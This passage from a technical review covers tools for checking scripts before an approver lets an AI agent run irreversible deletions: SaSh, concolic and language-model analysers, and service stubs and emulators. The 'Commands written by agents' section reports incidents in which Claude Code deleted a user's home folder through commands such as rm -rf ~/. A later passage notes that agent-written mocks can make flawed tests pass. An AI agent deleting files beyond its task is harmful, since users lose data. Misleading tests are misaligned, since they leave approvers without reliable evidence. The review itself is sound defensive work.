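Suppose the department adds `/srv/archive` to the list of critical paths. *P* has no condition on `month`, so *P* ∧ ¬*S* has the solution `month = ""`, and an ordinary search would find the danger. But *P* ∧ *S* also has a solution, `month = "2026-11"`, so by its stated rule SaSh gives no warning. Lazarek and colleagues argue that an analyser that considered every bad input would warn about most uses of `rm`. That is a good reason for this rule in a tool that developers run all day, but an approver about to allow an irreversible deletion may prefer the extra warning.

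SaSh makes other simplifications to stay fast. It goes through a loop three times unless it can determine exactly what the loop will process. It interprets `eval` only if it has the whole text passed to the command, and ignores `trap`, which sets code to run when the script receives a signal. It also merges states that differ only in details it doesn't model, such as the contents of a file.

### Searching the dangerous parts first

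Even with these assumptions, the Steam updater has 83 explicit branching points between the faulty assignment and the deletion. If each could go either way, there would be 2⁸³ paths, or about 10²⁵. SaSh therefore begins with a quick search that takes only one side of each branch. It counts the commands on each side that can destroy something, and follows the side with more. Given the line below, it follows the branch with `rm` and skips the one with `echo`:

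```sh
if [ -e $X ]; then rm $Y; else echo skip; fi
```

This *risk-directed search* may use up to a third of the time allowed. SaSh then explores both sides of branches in the usual way and reserves some time for the solver. It found the Steam bug in 4.8 seconds.

The risk-directed search made the most difference on debootstrap, a script that installs a basic Debian system. If the user left out an argument, the script could delete the current folder, which was the home folder for the person who reported the bug. The deletion is on line 510 of 518, after a loop that reads the script's options and has 20 possible cases on each round. SaSh found the bug within 30 seconds with the risk-directed search, but was still exploring those options after an hour without it.

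The search counts only commands that appear by name in the script's text, so a branch scores zero if it deletes files through a command stored in a variable or through a program without a specification.

### What SaSh found

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 programs with 116 documented bugs, collected from bug trackers and web forums. SaSh found 115 of them within 60 seconds. The optimisations account for 18 of those:

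| Version of SaSh | Bugs found in 1 second | Bugs found in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisations | 82 | 97 |
| Optimistic, without risk-directed search | 98 | 111 |
| Full | 97 | 115 |

ShellCheck found 42, even though the researchers gave it credit for any warning related to the bug. Eighteen of the 42 were in one backup script whose author had used the wrong symbol for comments. The researchers then rewrote the affected programs to express the same bugs differently, for example by moving the slash in the Steam updater. In the rewritten programs, SaSh found all 42 bugs and ShellCheck found none. This shows that a small change to a script can keep a bug from matching ShellCheck's patterns, but because the researchers chose the rewrites, the result can't be used to estimate how often ShellCheck would miss such bugs in new scripts.

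SaSh's 99% detection rate is probably too favourable as well. The researchers derived its eight classes of bug from a review of the same programs they tested it on. They also wrote the command specifications by hand, and a benchmark bug is much easier to find if someone has already described the commands involved. SaSh also found 70 previously unreported bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, which is better evidence that the method works on other scripts. The researchers confirmed each bug by hand, and the projects had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. Some of the bugs could delete the wrong files, usually because of missing quotation marks. Many others, such as an error check that could never run, only stopped a script from working.

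The evidence on false alarms is weaker. SaSh gave no warning about the documented bugs once they had been fixed, whereas ShellCheck still warned about 7 of the 42 it had found. But this test counts only warnings about the fixed bug, and SaSh's report on the Steam updater contains other warnings besides the one about `/*`. Lazarek and colleagues also don't report how many warnings they had to read to find the 70 new bugs. An approver would need that figure to judge how often SaSh would interrupt ordinary work.

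SaSh also analyzed 119 correct scripts in a test that measured only running time. It finished 77 of them within a second and 110 within a minute. Three analyses were still running after an hour because the scripts had many loops, conditions and file changes. Path explosion therefore affects few scripts of this kind, at least under SaSh's assumptions. But a finished analysis does not prove that a script is safe, because SaSh leaves out later loop iterations and most command failures.

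SaSh missed only one bug, a second fault in debootstrap. If a user asked the script to list the packages it would install and also named a target folder, it printed the list and then deleted the folder. SaSh couldn't identify the deletion as unwanted, since many scripts are supposed to delete a folder that the user names. It can treat every such folder as critical, but Lazarek and colleagues leave this option off by default because it would produce too many warnings.

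### Commands written by agents

Most of the benchmark is code that people wrote, but six of the 61 programs come from incidents in which Claude Code damaged or deleted a user's files. They contain eight of the 116 bugs. Willison (2025) quotes the command from one of them:

```sh
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The last argument is the user's home folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes another incident, in which Claude Code had created a folder named `~`. It later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell expanded `~` to the user's home folder before `rm` started. With quotation marks around the `~`, the command would have deleted the intended folder.

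SaSh found all eight bugs, taking at most 0.12 seconds for each program. These programs are only one to four lines long, so the result is little evidence of how SaSh would perform on longer scripts. The researchers also included them because something had already gone wrong. A fair estimate of how well SaSh would work on agent-written scripts would need a large sample of ordinary ones, most of them harmless.

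SaSh assumes that a command with no specification changes nothing, so such a command can delete a folder without causing a warning. For an approver, this is SaSh's most serious limit. The assumption suits bug-finding because it lets SaSh examine the rest of the script. CoLiS instead abandons the affected branch, which is one reason it completed only 40% of its scenarios, but its users can at least tell which analyses are incomplete.

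SaSh also can't analyse the code of a program that an agent starts from the shell. Like a rule check on the command line, it can't find the `rmtree` call in `invoices.py` when the command is `python invoices.py`. A general specification for `python` wouldn't help, because the effects depend on the file it runs. An approver would have to analyse `invoices.py` separately and give SaSh the result as a specification. Lazarek and colleagues suggest that volunteers or automatic tools could supply specifications for more commands, but a script that an agent has just written has no manual page to derive a specification from.

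## Concolic execution and language models as analysers

*Concolic execution* combines symbolic execution with ordinary runs. The engine runs a script on concrete values, records the path condition, and then solves for values that would make the script take a different path. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen introduced the method in 2005 with their tool DART. Sen and two other researchers published CUTE, a similar tool for C, in the same year. Some recent systems use a language model for parts of this work, and others skip the run and use a model to predict what the code will do.

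### Three rounds on the invoice script

Each round has three steps:

1. Run the script on concrete inputs and record every branch condition that depends on them.
2. Pick one condition, negate it, keep the conditions before it and discard those after it.
3. Have a solver find values that satisfy the result. These become the inputs for the next round.

The invoice script needs three *stubs*, stand-ins for commands or services that the analysis can't use directly. The first replaces the billing service and returns whatever reply the engine has chosen. The second logs each invoice meant for the auditors. The third replaces `shutil.rmtree` and logs the target folder instead of deleting it, then checks whether that folder is the whole archive.

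As before, *m* is the month, *n* is the number of invoices in the reply, and *x* is true if the reply has a `next`. The amount of the first invoice is *a*₁, and `archive_dir` is `/srv/archive`.

| Round | `month` | Reply | Conditions recorded, in order | Logged effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `2026-11` | One invoice of $500, no `next` | *n* ≥ 1; *a*₁ ≤ 10,000; *n* < 2; ¬*x* | One request |
| 2 | `2026-11` | No invoices, no `next` | *n* = 0; ¬*x*; ¬prefix("/", *m*); "/srv/archive/" + *m* ≠ "/srv/archive/" | One request, deletion of November's folder |
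| 3 | empty | No invoices, no `next` | The same, but with = in the last condition | One request, deletion of the whole archive |

The engine gets from round 1 to round 2 by negating *n* ≥ 1, and from round 2 to round 3 by negating the last condition. If it had negated *a*₁ ≤ 10,000 instead, the solver might have returned an invoice of $10,001, and the script would have posted it to the auditors.

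The condition that leads to round 3 comes from the `rmtree` stub. The script never tests whether `month` is empty, so without the stub's test, `2026-11` and the empty string would follow the same path, and nothing would lead the engine to try the empty string.

The script took every path in the table during execution. In purely symbolic execution, a mistake in the engine's model of Python can produce a path that no run would follow. In concolic execution, the same mistake produces an input that sends the script down a different path from the one the engine predicted, and the engine records the path the script took. The results still depend on the stubs. Round 3 proves that the script targets the archive if the month is empty and the service returns nothing, but it doesn't show whether the real service ever returns nothing.

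As with CrossHair, the drawback is that the script has to run. Without stubs, round 1 would send the department's real token over the network and round 2 would delete a real folder. The approver needs an isolated machine or container, a dummy token, and a way to restore the files before each round. Each round also takes at least as long as the script does, and there are as many paths as before.

### Language models that suggest inputs

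Like CrossHair, concolic tools for Python usually pass in objects that carry formulas, but these objects also carry concrete values. If the script passes one to a library function that the tool doesn't support, the function may return a plain value with no formula. If the invoice script passed `month` through such a function, round 2 would still reveal a deletion, but the engine could no longer connect the folder to `month`, so it couldn't solve for the input to round 3. *ConcoLixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) describes this loss of formulas as one of three common obstacles. The other two are conditions that the solver can't handle, such as checksums, and periods in which new inputs keep following old paths.

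ConcoLixir adds a language model to an existing tool, PyCT. The model suggests some inputs at the start. After that, the solver goes first, and the model makes further suggestions only when the solver fails or the runs stop reaching new lines. ConcoLixir executes each suggestion and learns only from what happens. Chen and colleagues measured line coverage, the share of a function's lines that the runs executed:

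| Functions tested | PyCT alone | Model's initial suggestions alone | ConcoLixir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 written for the test | 84.6% | 81.7% | 93.2% |
| 22 from real libraries | 57.0% | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| 75 selected automatically from two libraries | 61.7% | 77.3% | 78.7% |

The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and all 1,190 runs cost $1.63. In the last row, the initial suggestions account for nearly all of the gain. They can also reduce coverage. On one function that checks access rights, coverage fell from 100% to 77% because the suggested inputs changed the order of the search and used up part of a fixed budget.

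Line coverage is an imperfect guide for an approver. Rounds 2 and 3 execute the same lines of the invoice script, so a tool that looked only for new lines would record no progress from the input that destroys the archive. A language model asked for awkward values of `month` would probably still suggest an empty string.

### ConcoLLMic

Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Agentic Concolic Execution* (2026), give most of the engine's work to language models. Their system, ConcoLLMic, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and works as follows:

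1. A model inserts a logging statement at the start of each block of code, and an ordinary program checks that the markers fit together. The log is plain text, so the method works in any programming language and in programs that mix several.
2. ConcoLLMic runs the program and uses the log to remove the blocks that didn't execute. An agent reads the remaining code, chooses a branch to try next, and writes down what reaching it requires, in English, code or solver formulas.
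3. A second agent looks for an input that meets these requirements. It can run Python code and query the Z3 solver. Its answer is a short script that starts the program with the new input and any special surroundings it needs.
4. ConcoLLMic runs that script and keeps the input if it reaches the intended lines or any other new ones.

In one example, a program reads two numbers and fails if no more than 20 floating-point numbers lie between them. A conventional engine follows the loop that counts these numbers round by round and builds a formula with hundreds of clauses. ConcoLLMic's first agent stated the requirement in a sentence, and the second calculated a suitable pair with a few lines of Python. To reach code in the calculator `bc` that runs only when the computer can't supply more memory, an agent wrote a replacement memory allocator that fails after a set number of calls. An agent could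 similarly write a billing stub that returns an empty list.

Luo and colleagues tested ConcoLLMic on 12 real programs, eight in C or C++ and four that mix languages. They compared it with other tools only on the eight C or C++ programs, counting the branches that each tool's inputs executed. On average, ConcoLLMic covered 233% more branches than KLEE and 115% more than SymSan, the best of the other symbolic tools. The other tools ran for 48 hours, while ConcoLLMic stopped once it had gone 30 minutes without progress, after about four hours on average across the 12 programs. The comparison with KLEE was probably fair, since one of KLEE's creators, Cristian Cadar, is a co-author of the paper. But the other tools only partly support two of the eight programs, so some of the gap may be due to features they lack.

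ConcoLLMic found 11 previously unknown bugs, mostly memory leaks and arithmetic overflows, and developers have confirmed or fixed nine. None of the comparison tools found more than five of the 11.

Testing one program with ConcoLLMic cost $54 on average, ranging from $20 to $94. Each new input took 69 seconds and cost 21 cents. On `bc`, a conventional tool called SymCC produced inputs about 800 times as fast. But ConcoLLMic's inputs were far better chosen, and it matched the best competing symbolic tool's 48-hour result with only 31 of them, in about half an hour and for about $6. ConcoLLMic also analysed 26 floating-point programs of at most 242 lines, which are closer in length to an agent's script. These took just under eight minutes and cost $1.05 each. That could be acceptable before an irreversible deletion, but hardly before every command.

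The conference reviewers were concerned that the test programs were few and small. The programs are also mostly established tools for reading or converting data, so the results provide little evidence about scripts that an agent writes for one task.

### Analysing one group of paths at a time

AutoExe, from Li and colleagues, analyses a program without running it or using a solver. It splits the program into groups of paths and asks a language model whether a stated condition always holds for each group. A group contains all the paths that execute the same statements, so runs with one, two or 300 empty pages belong together. The number of groups is therefore finite even when there are infinitely many paths.

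AutoExe keeps each group's path condition as ordinary code. It removes lines that don't affect the question and turns the tests that define the group into assumptions. For invoice runs with no invoices, the result would look roughly like this:

```python
month, archive_dir = sys.argv[1], sys.argv[2]
page = 1
while page:
    reply = requests.get(BILLING_URL, ...).json()
    assume(not reply["invoices"])
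    page = reply.get("next")
target = os.path.join(archive_dir, month)
```

The approver could then ask whether `target` is always a folder inside the archive. The lines about large invoices and auditors are gone.

This helps because a model that reads a whole program may judge what the code is meant to do instead of what it does. In one example, a function rounds a number to the nearest integer, and the condition to check is that the result is never further from zero than the input. The condition fails for 1.5, which the function rounds to 2. GPT-4o mini read the whole function and answered that the condition always holds, but it recognised the violation when it read only the code for positive inputs that end in .5.

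Li and colleagues tested seven open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. On 85 Python programs with conditions in plain English, average accuracy was 91.1% with AutoExe and 86.4% when the model read the whole program. On 31 programs with harder, handwritten conditions, the averages were 72.4% and 65.9%. One model, Gemma 3 27B, did worse with AutoExe on both sets. The benefit was larger on five known crashes in Linux desktop programs. Two small models each identified three of the five crashes from AutoExe's excerpts. Each identified only one from the full text of the relevant functions and none from whole files.

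Splitting a program also gives the model more groups to classify. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless groups and its errors are independent, a harmless script with ten groups will raise a false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A harmful script passes if the model fails to flag the one group that contains the harm.

### Predicting a run without making it

A language model can also read a script and its inputs and predict the result directly. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests this on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard programming contests. The models could not run code. GPT-5.6 Sol did best:

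| What the model had to predict | High reasoning effort | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output of a shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output of a longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

An approver often needs the kind of answer in the last two rows, because the folder that a script passes to `rmtree` is an intermediate value. Some code was even harder, such as a library routine for network flows. GPT-5.6 Sol with high effort answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and no other model answered any correctly.

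Most agent scripts involve less calculation than a contest problem, so these figures may be too pessimistic for them. But the benchmark supplies every input, whereas an approver doesn't know what the billing service will return.

Familiar names can also mislead a model. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave open models the formal rules of a small language and asked whether programs would run or stop with an error. The models did especially badly when the rules changed the meaning of familiar symbols, for example by making `+` subtract. They also did worse on longer, more complex programs. A model might similarly misjudge a script that calls a project's own `archive` function if that function deletes files.

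Approvers usually want to know what a script can do on any input, not just one. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, asked 14 models such questions about 500 C programs of up to 400 lines. Half of the programs had a fault, such as a memory error or a loop that might never end. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared 98.3% of the sound programs and caught 92.0% of the faulty ones, but only 77.7% of the faulty programs between 101 and 200 lines long. Four models caught fewer than half of the faulty programs. The researchers didn't turn on extended reasoning for this comparison, so the models may be able to do better.

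The 14 models together missed 1,069 faults. In 44% of cases the model failed to identify the input that triggers the fault, and in 27% it identified the fault but dismissed it. One program subtracts 2 from a non-negative whole number until it reaches zero. If the number is odd, it skips zero and wraps around to a huge value, so the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3 identified the wraparound but still concluded that the loop must end. The empty month in the invoice script is also an easy input to overlook.

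Training can improve these predictions. Meta trained its Code World Model partly on records of what the Python interpreter does as programs run. In an 8-billion-parameter version, adding these records raised accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, hardly changed.

Bayer and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 reports in which a symbolic execution engine had proved a fault. With reasoning on, the trained model caught 67.3% of faulty programs, compared with 49.4% for the original model without reasoning. Reasoning alone had not helped the original. The share of sound programs it cleared fell from 90.7% to 78.0%, because it more often ran out of space before giving an answer.

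### Errors that a run exposes

A wrong suggestion from a language model does little damage if someone tests it by running the script. If a model proposes a value of `month` that is supposed to reach the deletion and doesn't, the run reveals the error. But if the model wrongly classifies a path as impossible and the engine drops it, no run tests that classification, and any harm on that path goes undetected. ConcoLixir therefore never uses its model to determine whether a path is possible. As with models that choose summaries for an abstract interpreter, a bad answer can waste time but can't rule out a real behaviour.

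Models make both kinds of mistake. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* tests models from 2025 or earlier on both tasks. When the researchers asked for an input that follows a given path, with 103 branch tests on average, the best model succeeded 65.6% of the time, and running the program exposed every failure. They also had models classify 2,010 paths as possible, impossible or ending in a division by zero. The models could tell these apart to some extent, but long reasoning sometimes led them to wrong answers. The researchers detected these errors by comparing the answers with labels they had assigned by hand.

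Letting a solver make the final decision doesn't fully solve the problem. LLM4PFA, the system in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025), filters out false alarms from bug-finding tools. A language model extracts the conditions along a path and translates them for Z3, which decides whether they can all hold. If the model adds a condition that isn't in the code, Z3 can correctly find a contradiction in the wrong formula. For the invoice script, a model might add the condition that every month has at least one invoice (*n* ≥ 1). The deletion requires *n* = 0, so Z3 would find a contradiction and the system would dismiss a justified warning.

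An approver can guard against this by asking which conditions conflict and where each came from. Here *n* = 0 comes from the script and *n* ≥ 1 from the model's guess about the billing service, so the path should stay on the list until someone checks that guess.

A run doesn't expose every bad suggestion from a model. If the model proposes an unrealistic billing reply, the stub returns it anyway. Luo and colleagues state that concolic execution based on language models can't be used to verify programs, so a harmful input may exist even if ConcoLLMic reports finding none.

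## Stubs for commands and remote services

The billing service's reply determines whether the archive survives, and no analysis of the invoice script can inspect that service. Every method described so far uses stubs for such gaps. An abstract interpreter needs a summary of `shutil.rmtree`, SaSh treats a command without a specification as changing nothing, and the concolic runs used invented billing replies. A verdict such as "this script can't delete the archive" therefore holds only if the stubs behave like the functions, commands and services they replace.

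Let *R* be the set of all sequences of replies that the real service could give, and *S* the set that the stub can give. (They are sequences because a reply may depend on earlier calls.)

- If *R* ⊆ *S*, the stub covers everything the real service might do. A sound analysis that finds no harm with this stub has proved that the real script does none either. A warning may still rest on replies that never occur.
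- If *S* ⊆ *R*, the stub returns only what the real service could return. Any harm that the analysis finds can really happen, but finding none proves little.

### Five stubs for the billing service

Suppose an engine analyses the invoice script with `archive_dir` set to `/srv/archive` and `month` unknown. The simplest stub gives every request the same *fixed reply*. Someone who only wants the script to run would probably choose a typical reply, such as a single $500 invoice and no `next`. With that reply, `count` is always 1 after the loop, so the engine proves that the script never deletes anything, whatever the month. That conclusion is wrong for the real service, even though it follows from the stub.

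An *unconstrained reply* can be anything, so the engine misses nothing. But it also warns that the script may delete the archive, post any amount of data to the auditors, crash on a malformed reply or loop forever, and the approver can't tell which of these could actually happen.

A *recorded reply* comes from the real service. Suppose the recording for November has three pages with 212 invoices, 40 of them above $10,000. The script makes 43 calls and deletes nothing, which is correct for November. No recording exists for a month without invoices. Replay tools typically answer an unknown request with a default error or an empty response, and either would probably crash the script before its last line. An approver could mistake that crash for evidence that the archive is safe.

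A *written specification* states rules for the replies:

1. If `month` has the form YYYY-MM, the service returns that month's invoices, if there are any.
2. For any other `month`, it returns an error message with no `invoices` field.
3. `next` is missing on the last page and otherwise one more than the current page. No month has more than 100 pages.

With these rules, the engine can prove that the script won't delete the whole archive, because an empty `month` makes `reply["invoices"]` raise an error that stops the script before the deletion. This proof depends on rule 2, which somebody wrote from documentation or memory. If the rule is wrong and the real service returns an empty list, the script deletes the whole archive.

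The last option is a *language model* that makes up a reply to each request. For a month with no invoices, it might return an error, an empty list or every invoice on file. All three are plausible, and the model cannot check which one the real service would return.

| Stub | Can the script delete the whole archive? | Does the script stop? | When the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply with one invoice | No | Yes, after one request | Only if the real service always returns an invoice |
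| Unconstrained reply | Yes | Perhaps never | A "no" would always be right, but a "yes" may be a false alarm |
| Recorded replies for November | No | Yes, after 43 calls | For November, until the invoices change |
| Written specification | No | Yes, after at most 100 pages | If all three rules are true |
| Language model | Depends on the reply it makes up | Usually | No guarantee either way |

### Caruca and specifications for commands

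Lazarek and colleagues wrote SaSh's command specifications by hand, which is slow work for the thousands of commands that scripts use. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, describe a system that derives them automatically:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the command's manual page and lists its flags, options and arguments, each with a type such as "path" or "integer". Caruca uses the model for nothing else.
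2. Caruca generates many calls to the command and pairs each with several states of the file system. A path may lead to a file, an empty folder, a folder with one item in it, or nothing. Its parent folder may be missing too.
3. It runs every pair in a sandbox that diverts all changes to a temporary layer. It logs the file operations and compares the files before and after.
4. It turns each observation into a rule. The starting state becomes the requirement, and the observed changes become the effect.

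When Caruca runs `rm p` and `p` is a file, the log contains a read and a deletion of `p`. When `p` is a folder, the command fails and nothing changes. Those two runs give a rule for success and a rule for failure, much like the ones SaSh uses.

The number of combinations grows very quickly, and Caruca generates 8,749,056 for `rm` alone. To find out which combinations matter, the researchers counted flags and options in about 665,000 command calls from public shell scripts on GitHub. Almost two-thirds of the calls had none, and 99.6% had at most two, so Caruca tries up to four by default. Agents may combine flags differently from the people who wrote most of those scripts, so the same limit could cover a smaller share of agents' commands.

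Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of the 60 commands that already had handwritten ones in at least one of four existing tools. The exception was `git`, which needs a folder containing a repository, and Caruca doesn't create one. Shseer, an analyser that looks for file-deletion bugs in shell scripts, found the bug in all 12 of its test scripts when it used Caruca's specifications. The language model's lists matched the researchers' own for 116 of 120 commands, and the mistakes were small, such as three missing options for `sort`.

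The main drawback is machine time. With up to four flags, Caruca finished 80 of the 120 commands within an hour, and 24 would take more than a day. With up to two flags, 103 take at most an hour, and only the image converter `convert` would take more than a day. The researchers stopped each run at five hours and projected the longer times. Caruca has to process each version of a command only once, after which every analysis can reuse the result.

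Caruca's specifications cover only what a command does to files. For a download command, they would include the file it saves but not the data it sends. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables or create symbolic links, so it can miss behaviour that depends on either.

Lamprou and colleagues report that Caruca's runs cover 97.8% of the command calls in their GitHub collection, but only 10% match a run exactly. Most of the rest count as covered because the researchers treat any two pieces of text as equivalent arguments. This is reasonable for `echo`, which only prints its argument, but they acknowledge that it fails for `xargs`, which runs whatever command is named in the text.

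Caruca can also test one specific call, such as `python invoices.py "" /srv/archive`. Its sandbox, as described, isolates files, users and processes but not the network, so the invoice script would contact the real billing service with the real token.

### Recordings and emulators

Caruca can run `rm` millions of times because it has its own copy, but the department has no spare copy of the billing service, so it has to record the service's responses or imitate the service.

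A record-and-replay tool saves real requests with their replies and later answers each new request with the saved reply that fits it best. *From Network Traces to System Responses* (2015) proposed deriving replies from recorded network traffic because the detailed knowledge an expert needs to write a model of a service is often unavailable for older services.

Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, measured how often such stubs give the right reply. The test had 110 scenarios from three systems built out of small cooperating services, including two demonstration web shops. A stub passed a scenario if its status codes, the structure of its replies and the values that the caller uses all agreed with the real service's:

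| Stub | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | 0% |
| Rules mined from recorded traffic | 1% |
| Closest real reply, adapted to the request | 7% |
| Language model with traffic summaries and the caller's code | 18% |
| The same, plus one example reply for each kind of request | 40% |
| Language model that also has the service's source code | 93% |

The top two rows put replay at a disadvantage. For two of the three systems, the recordings lacked the content of the replies, so the stubs had nothing to return. The third stub had real replies but passed only 7%, mainly because Zhang deliberately chose many scenarios that the recordings didn't cover. In one scenario, a payment service refuses any charge above $100. The recordings contained no refusal, so the replay stub approved a charge of $100.01.

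The invoice script has the same problem. It deletes only when the list of invoices is empty, and recordings from ordinary months contain invoices, so even a large archive of recordings could lack the empty reply that triggers the deletion.

Large cloud providers have *emulators*, programs that imitate a service on the developer's machine and keep track of what earlier calls changed. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues sent identical calls to two popular emulators and to the real services from Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Of 255 operations, 94 (37%) behaved differently. The emulators' developers had certified 37 of those 94 as fully supported.

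The researchers also ran the test suites of ten software projects on both the emulator and the real service, and 100 tests gave different results. Of these, 96 passed only on the emulator. One project accounts for 79 of them, so the exact ratio means little. But an approver should worry most about this kind of error, because a script that passes its trial run and then fails halfway through the real one can delete files without replacing them.

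Emulators also leave out many operations. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* that the emulator Moto covers 31% of the operations of EC2, the AWS service for renting virtual machines, and 11% of those of the AWS network firewall. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write an emulator from the AWS documentation. The emulator had to follow a restricted form, in which each resource has a list of attributes, a list of operations that may change them, and conditions that must hold first. It agreed with the real cloud on 11 of 12 short sequences of calls. An emulator that the same model wrote in ordinary code, without these restrictions, agreed on 3.

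Twelve sequences are far too few to establish an error rate. Still, this approach gives the approver rules to check against the documentation, such as "refuse to delete a network that still has a gateway". Checking is much harder when a model generates each reply as the request arrives.

### Mocks written by coding agents

Programmers call the stubs in a program's own tests *mocks*, and coding agents write many of them. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1.2 million code changes from 2025 in 2,168 public projects. Among changes to tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but less effective at checking real interactions.

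The study counts mocks but doesn't measure their accuracy. Agents may also work on different tasks than people do, which could explain part of the gap.

A mock is poor evidence for an approver if the agent that wrote the script also wrote the mock. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the billing service rejects an empty month. Its mock will return an error, the script will stop before the deletion, and the test will pass. Because the script and the mock contain the same mistake, the passing test doesn't show how the script will behave with the real service.

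### Language models that imitate services

In 2024, ToolEmu introduced the idea of using a language model to stand in for an agent's tools. According to *CM2* (2026), the purpose was to find risky behaviour without building or connecting the real tools. An agent could appear to send an email or move money when the model had only written a believable result. Zhang points out that ToolEmu's developers checked whether these results were plausible but did not compare them with a real service's replies. Plausible results may be enough to reveal that an agent would do something dangerous, but they can't establish what a particular script will do to a particular service.

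Later systems used the idea mainly to train agents. In Simia, a large model produces a tool's replies from the tool's definition and the calls so far. GTM is a much smaller model that imitates more than 20,000 tools.

Researchers have since begun to measure accuracy. In *Gecko* (2026), language models that check each call before making up a reply detected every call with incorrect syntax, but only 63% to 71% of those that were well formed but wrong in meaning. An empty `month` is a well-formed string, so a service's rule against it is the kind these models often miss.

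Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested whether models can keep track of what a call changes. They gave seven models the current data, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for both the reply and the resulting changes. There were 400 cases:

| Model | Reply right, when data changes | Data right, when data changes | Data right, when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% | 100% |
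| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% | 100% |

A model can thus correctly report that a deletion succeeded but get the remaining data wrong. The agent sees no sign of the error until a later call depends on that data. The scores are somewhat too low because answers had to match exactly and some fields, such as timestamps, can't be predicted. The models also answered without extended reasoning.

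These results are compatible with the 93% in Zhang's test, which checked only replies and ignored values that naturally vary. Replies matter more than stored data for the invoice script, because it only reads from the billing service. A script that deletes records and then counts what is left would be much more exposed to such errors.

A stronger model helps little if the necessary information is missing. Zhang gave two stronger models 90 scenarios that the first model had failed without the service's source code, and together the two solved only 11.

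*Firefly* (2026) combines recordings of real calls with a model. If a new call means the same as a recorded one, the model returns the recorded reply unchanged. If the two calls differ in a minor detail, such as the file format, the model adapts the recorded reply. It rejects any other call with an error. In the researchers' evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. An approver would need to know which replies the model had adapted, and should treat a rejection as a gap in the recordings, since the real service might have answered.

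### Six ways in which a stub can be wrong

- *Missing error replies.* If nobody has set a certain configuration, Amazon's S3 storage service returns a "not found" error, but the emulator LocalStack returns success with an empty result, as Mazhar and colleagues found. The invoice script never checks whether a request succeeded. If the billing service responds to an outage with an error code and an empty list, the script deletes the month's folder. A stub that never fails can't reveal this.
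- *Lost state between calls.* When a program asks Azure to restore a deleted container of files, the files come back. Microsoft's emulator gives the same reply and creates an empty container.
- *Version drift.* A stub can be right when someone writes it and wrong a month later. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the cloud as a moving target but don't measure how fast emulators fall behind. If the billing service renamed `next` to `next_page`, the script would stop after one page and miss large invoices on the others. An older stub would still supply `next`, and the script would appear to work.
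- *Permissions.* Emulators often accept requests that the real service would refuse for lack of authorisation. This accounts for 8% of the differences that Mazhar and colleagues found. Some services hide records instead of refusing access. If the billing token had no access to November, such a service would return an empty list, and the script would delete November's folder.
- *Rate limits.* *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) tests banking software on an emulated AWS that doesn't reproduce the real services' delays or their limits on request rates. If the billing service refused the third page for this reason, the invoice script would probably crash after reporting some of the large invoices. Running it again would report them twice.
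- *Concurrent changes.* Azure deletes a container in the background, so a program that immediately creates a new one with the same name gets an error. The emulator finishes the deletion before it replies, which hides the error. In the invoice script, a clerk could enter an invoice after the service has returned an empty list and before the script deletes the folder.

### Testing a stub against the real service

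An approver can test much of a stub by sending the same requests to it and to the real service.

1. **List the replies that the verdict depends on.** The path conditions from symbolic execution already contain them. For the invoice script, the most important is the reply to an empty month.
2. **Collect read-only requests.** Logs of real traffic supply the common ones. Someone has to add the awkward ones, such as an empty month, a month with no invoices, a page beyond the last, and an invalid token. Some requests that look read-only have side effects, for example marking a message as read, so the service's documentation needs checking first. The cost is usually small. One project's 189 tests make over 120,000 calls to Azure, and Mazhar and colleagues paid $74.50 to run them all 500 times.
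3. **Start both from the same data.** A stub with 200 invoices will disagree with a service that has 212 even if its rules are perfect. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), researchers compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 real interactions, half of them failures. They first reconstructed the data that the real tool had at the time and loaded it into the simulation.
4. **Compare the replies in stages.** Zhang's checker begins with status codes and structure, then applies fixed rules to the values and ignores those that should differ, such as timestamps. Two language models judge the unclear cases, and a person decides if they disagree. The scoring guide in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which evaluates models that imitate tools, specifically includes empty results, "not found" replies and errors.
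5. **Correct the stub, not the test.** Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes agents that run one test suite against both AWS and an emulator. Whenever a test fails only on the emulator, they change the emulator and add a test for that difference. If they relaxed the original test instead, the difference would remain.
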